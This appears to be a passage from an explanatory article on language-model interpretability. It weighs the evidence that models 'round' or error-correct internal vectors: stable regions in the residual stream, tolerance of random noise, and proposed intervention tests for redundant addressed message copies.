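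### Stable regions

A decoder that rounds 6.999 to 7 gives the same output for a range of inputs. If language models corrected errors in a similar way, small changes to their internal vectors should barely affect the output, while larger ones should change it suddenly.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually changed a vector from its value for one text to its value for another. The model's output stayed nearly constant over part of the way, within a stable region, and then changed rapidly. These regions appeared during training and were more distinct in larger models. Texts with similar meanings tended to fall in the same region.

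This is the best evidence here for something like rounding, but it does not show what the rounding is for. A model's choice of next word is often stable just because one word scores far above the others. Softmax has the same effect inside an attention head, where small changes to the scores make little difference when one score is much higher than the rest. Such stable regions would suppress some errors even if training never directly rewarded error correction.

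Tolerance of random noise is even weaker evidence. In Feng and Steinhardt's experiment, random vectors left accuracy at 97% or more, while vectors of the same length in the right direction reversed the answers. In a high-dimensional space, a random vector is nearly orthogonal to any particular direction, so it barely changes the information stored along that direction. The identifiers showed no sign of being rounded to a fixed set of codes, since many combinations of them also worked.

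### The search for redundant packets

No published study appears to have found redundant addressed packets in a trained language model. A study would need to show that a head's value vector holds several separate copies of the same message, labelled with its source or destination, and that a later layer recovers the message from a copy that no other message has interfered with.

Interventions could test this. Damaging one intact copy should leave the output unchanged, but damaging all of them should destroy the message. If the model also had something like validity marks, changing a mark should make it accept a mixture or ignore an intact copy. Ordinary tests that remove whole heads cannot show these effects, because they remove all of a sender's copies at once.

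Current methods could miss a packet code, so the lack of evidence for one is not strong evidence that language models don't use one. Oh and Demberg note that their interventions may underestimate information that is nonlinear or spread over several subspaces, and a packet code would probably be both.

One reason to expect such packets to be rare, however, is that most lookups researchers have found fetch one item at a time and can return to the source for another. A model that reads this way seldom has to separate several messages from one average, which is the problem the packets solve.
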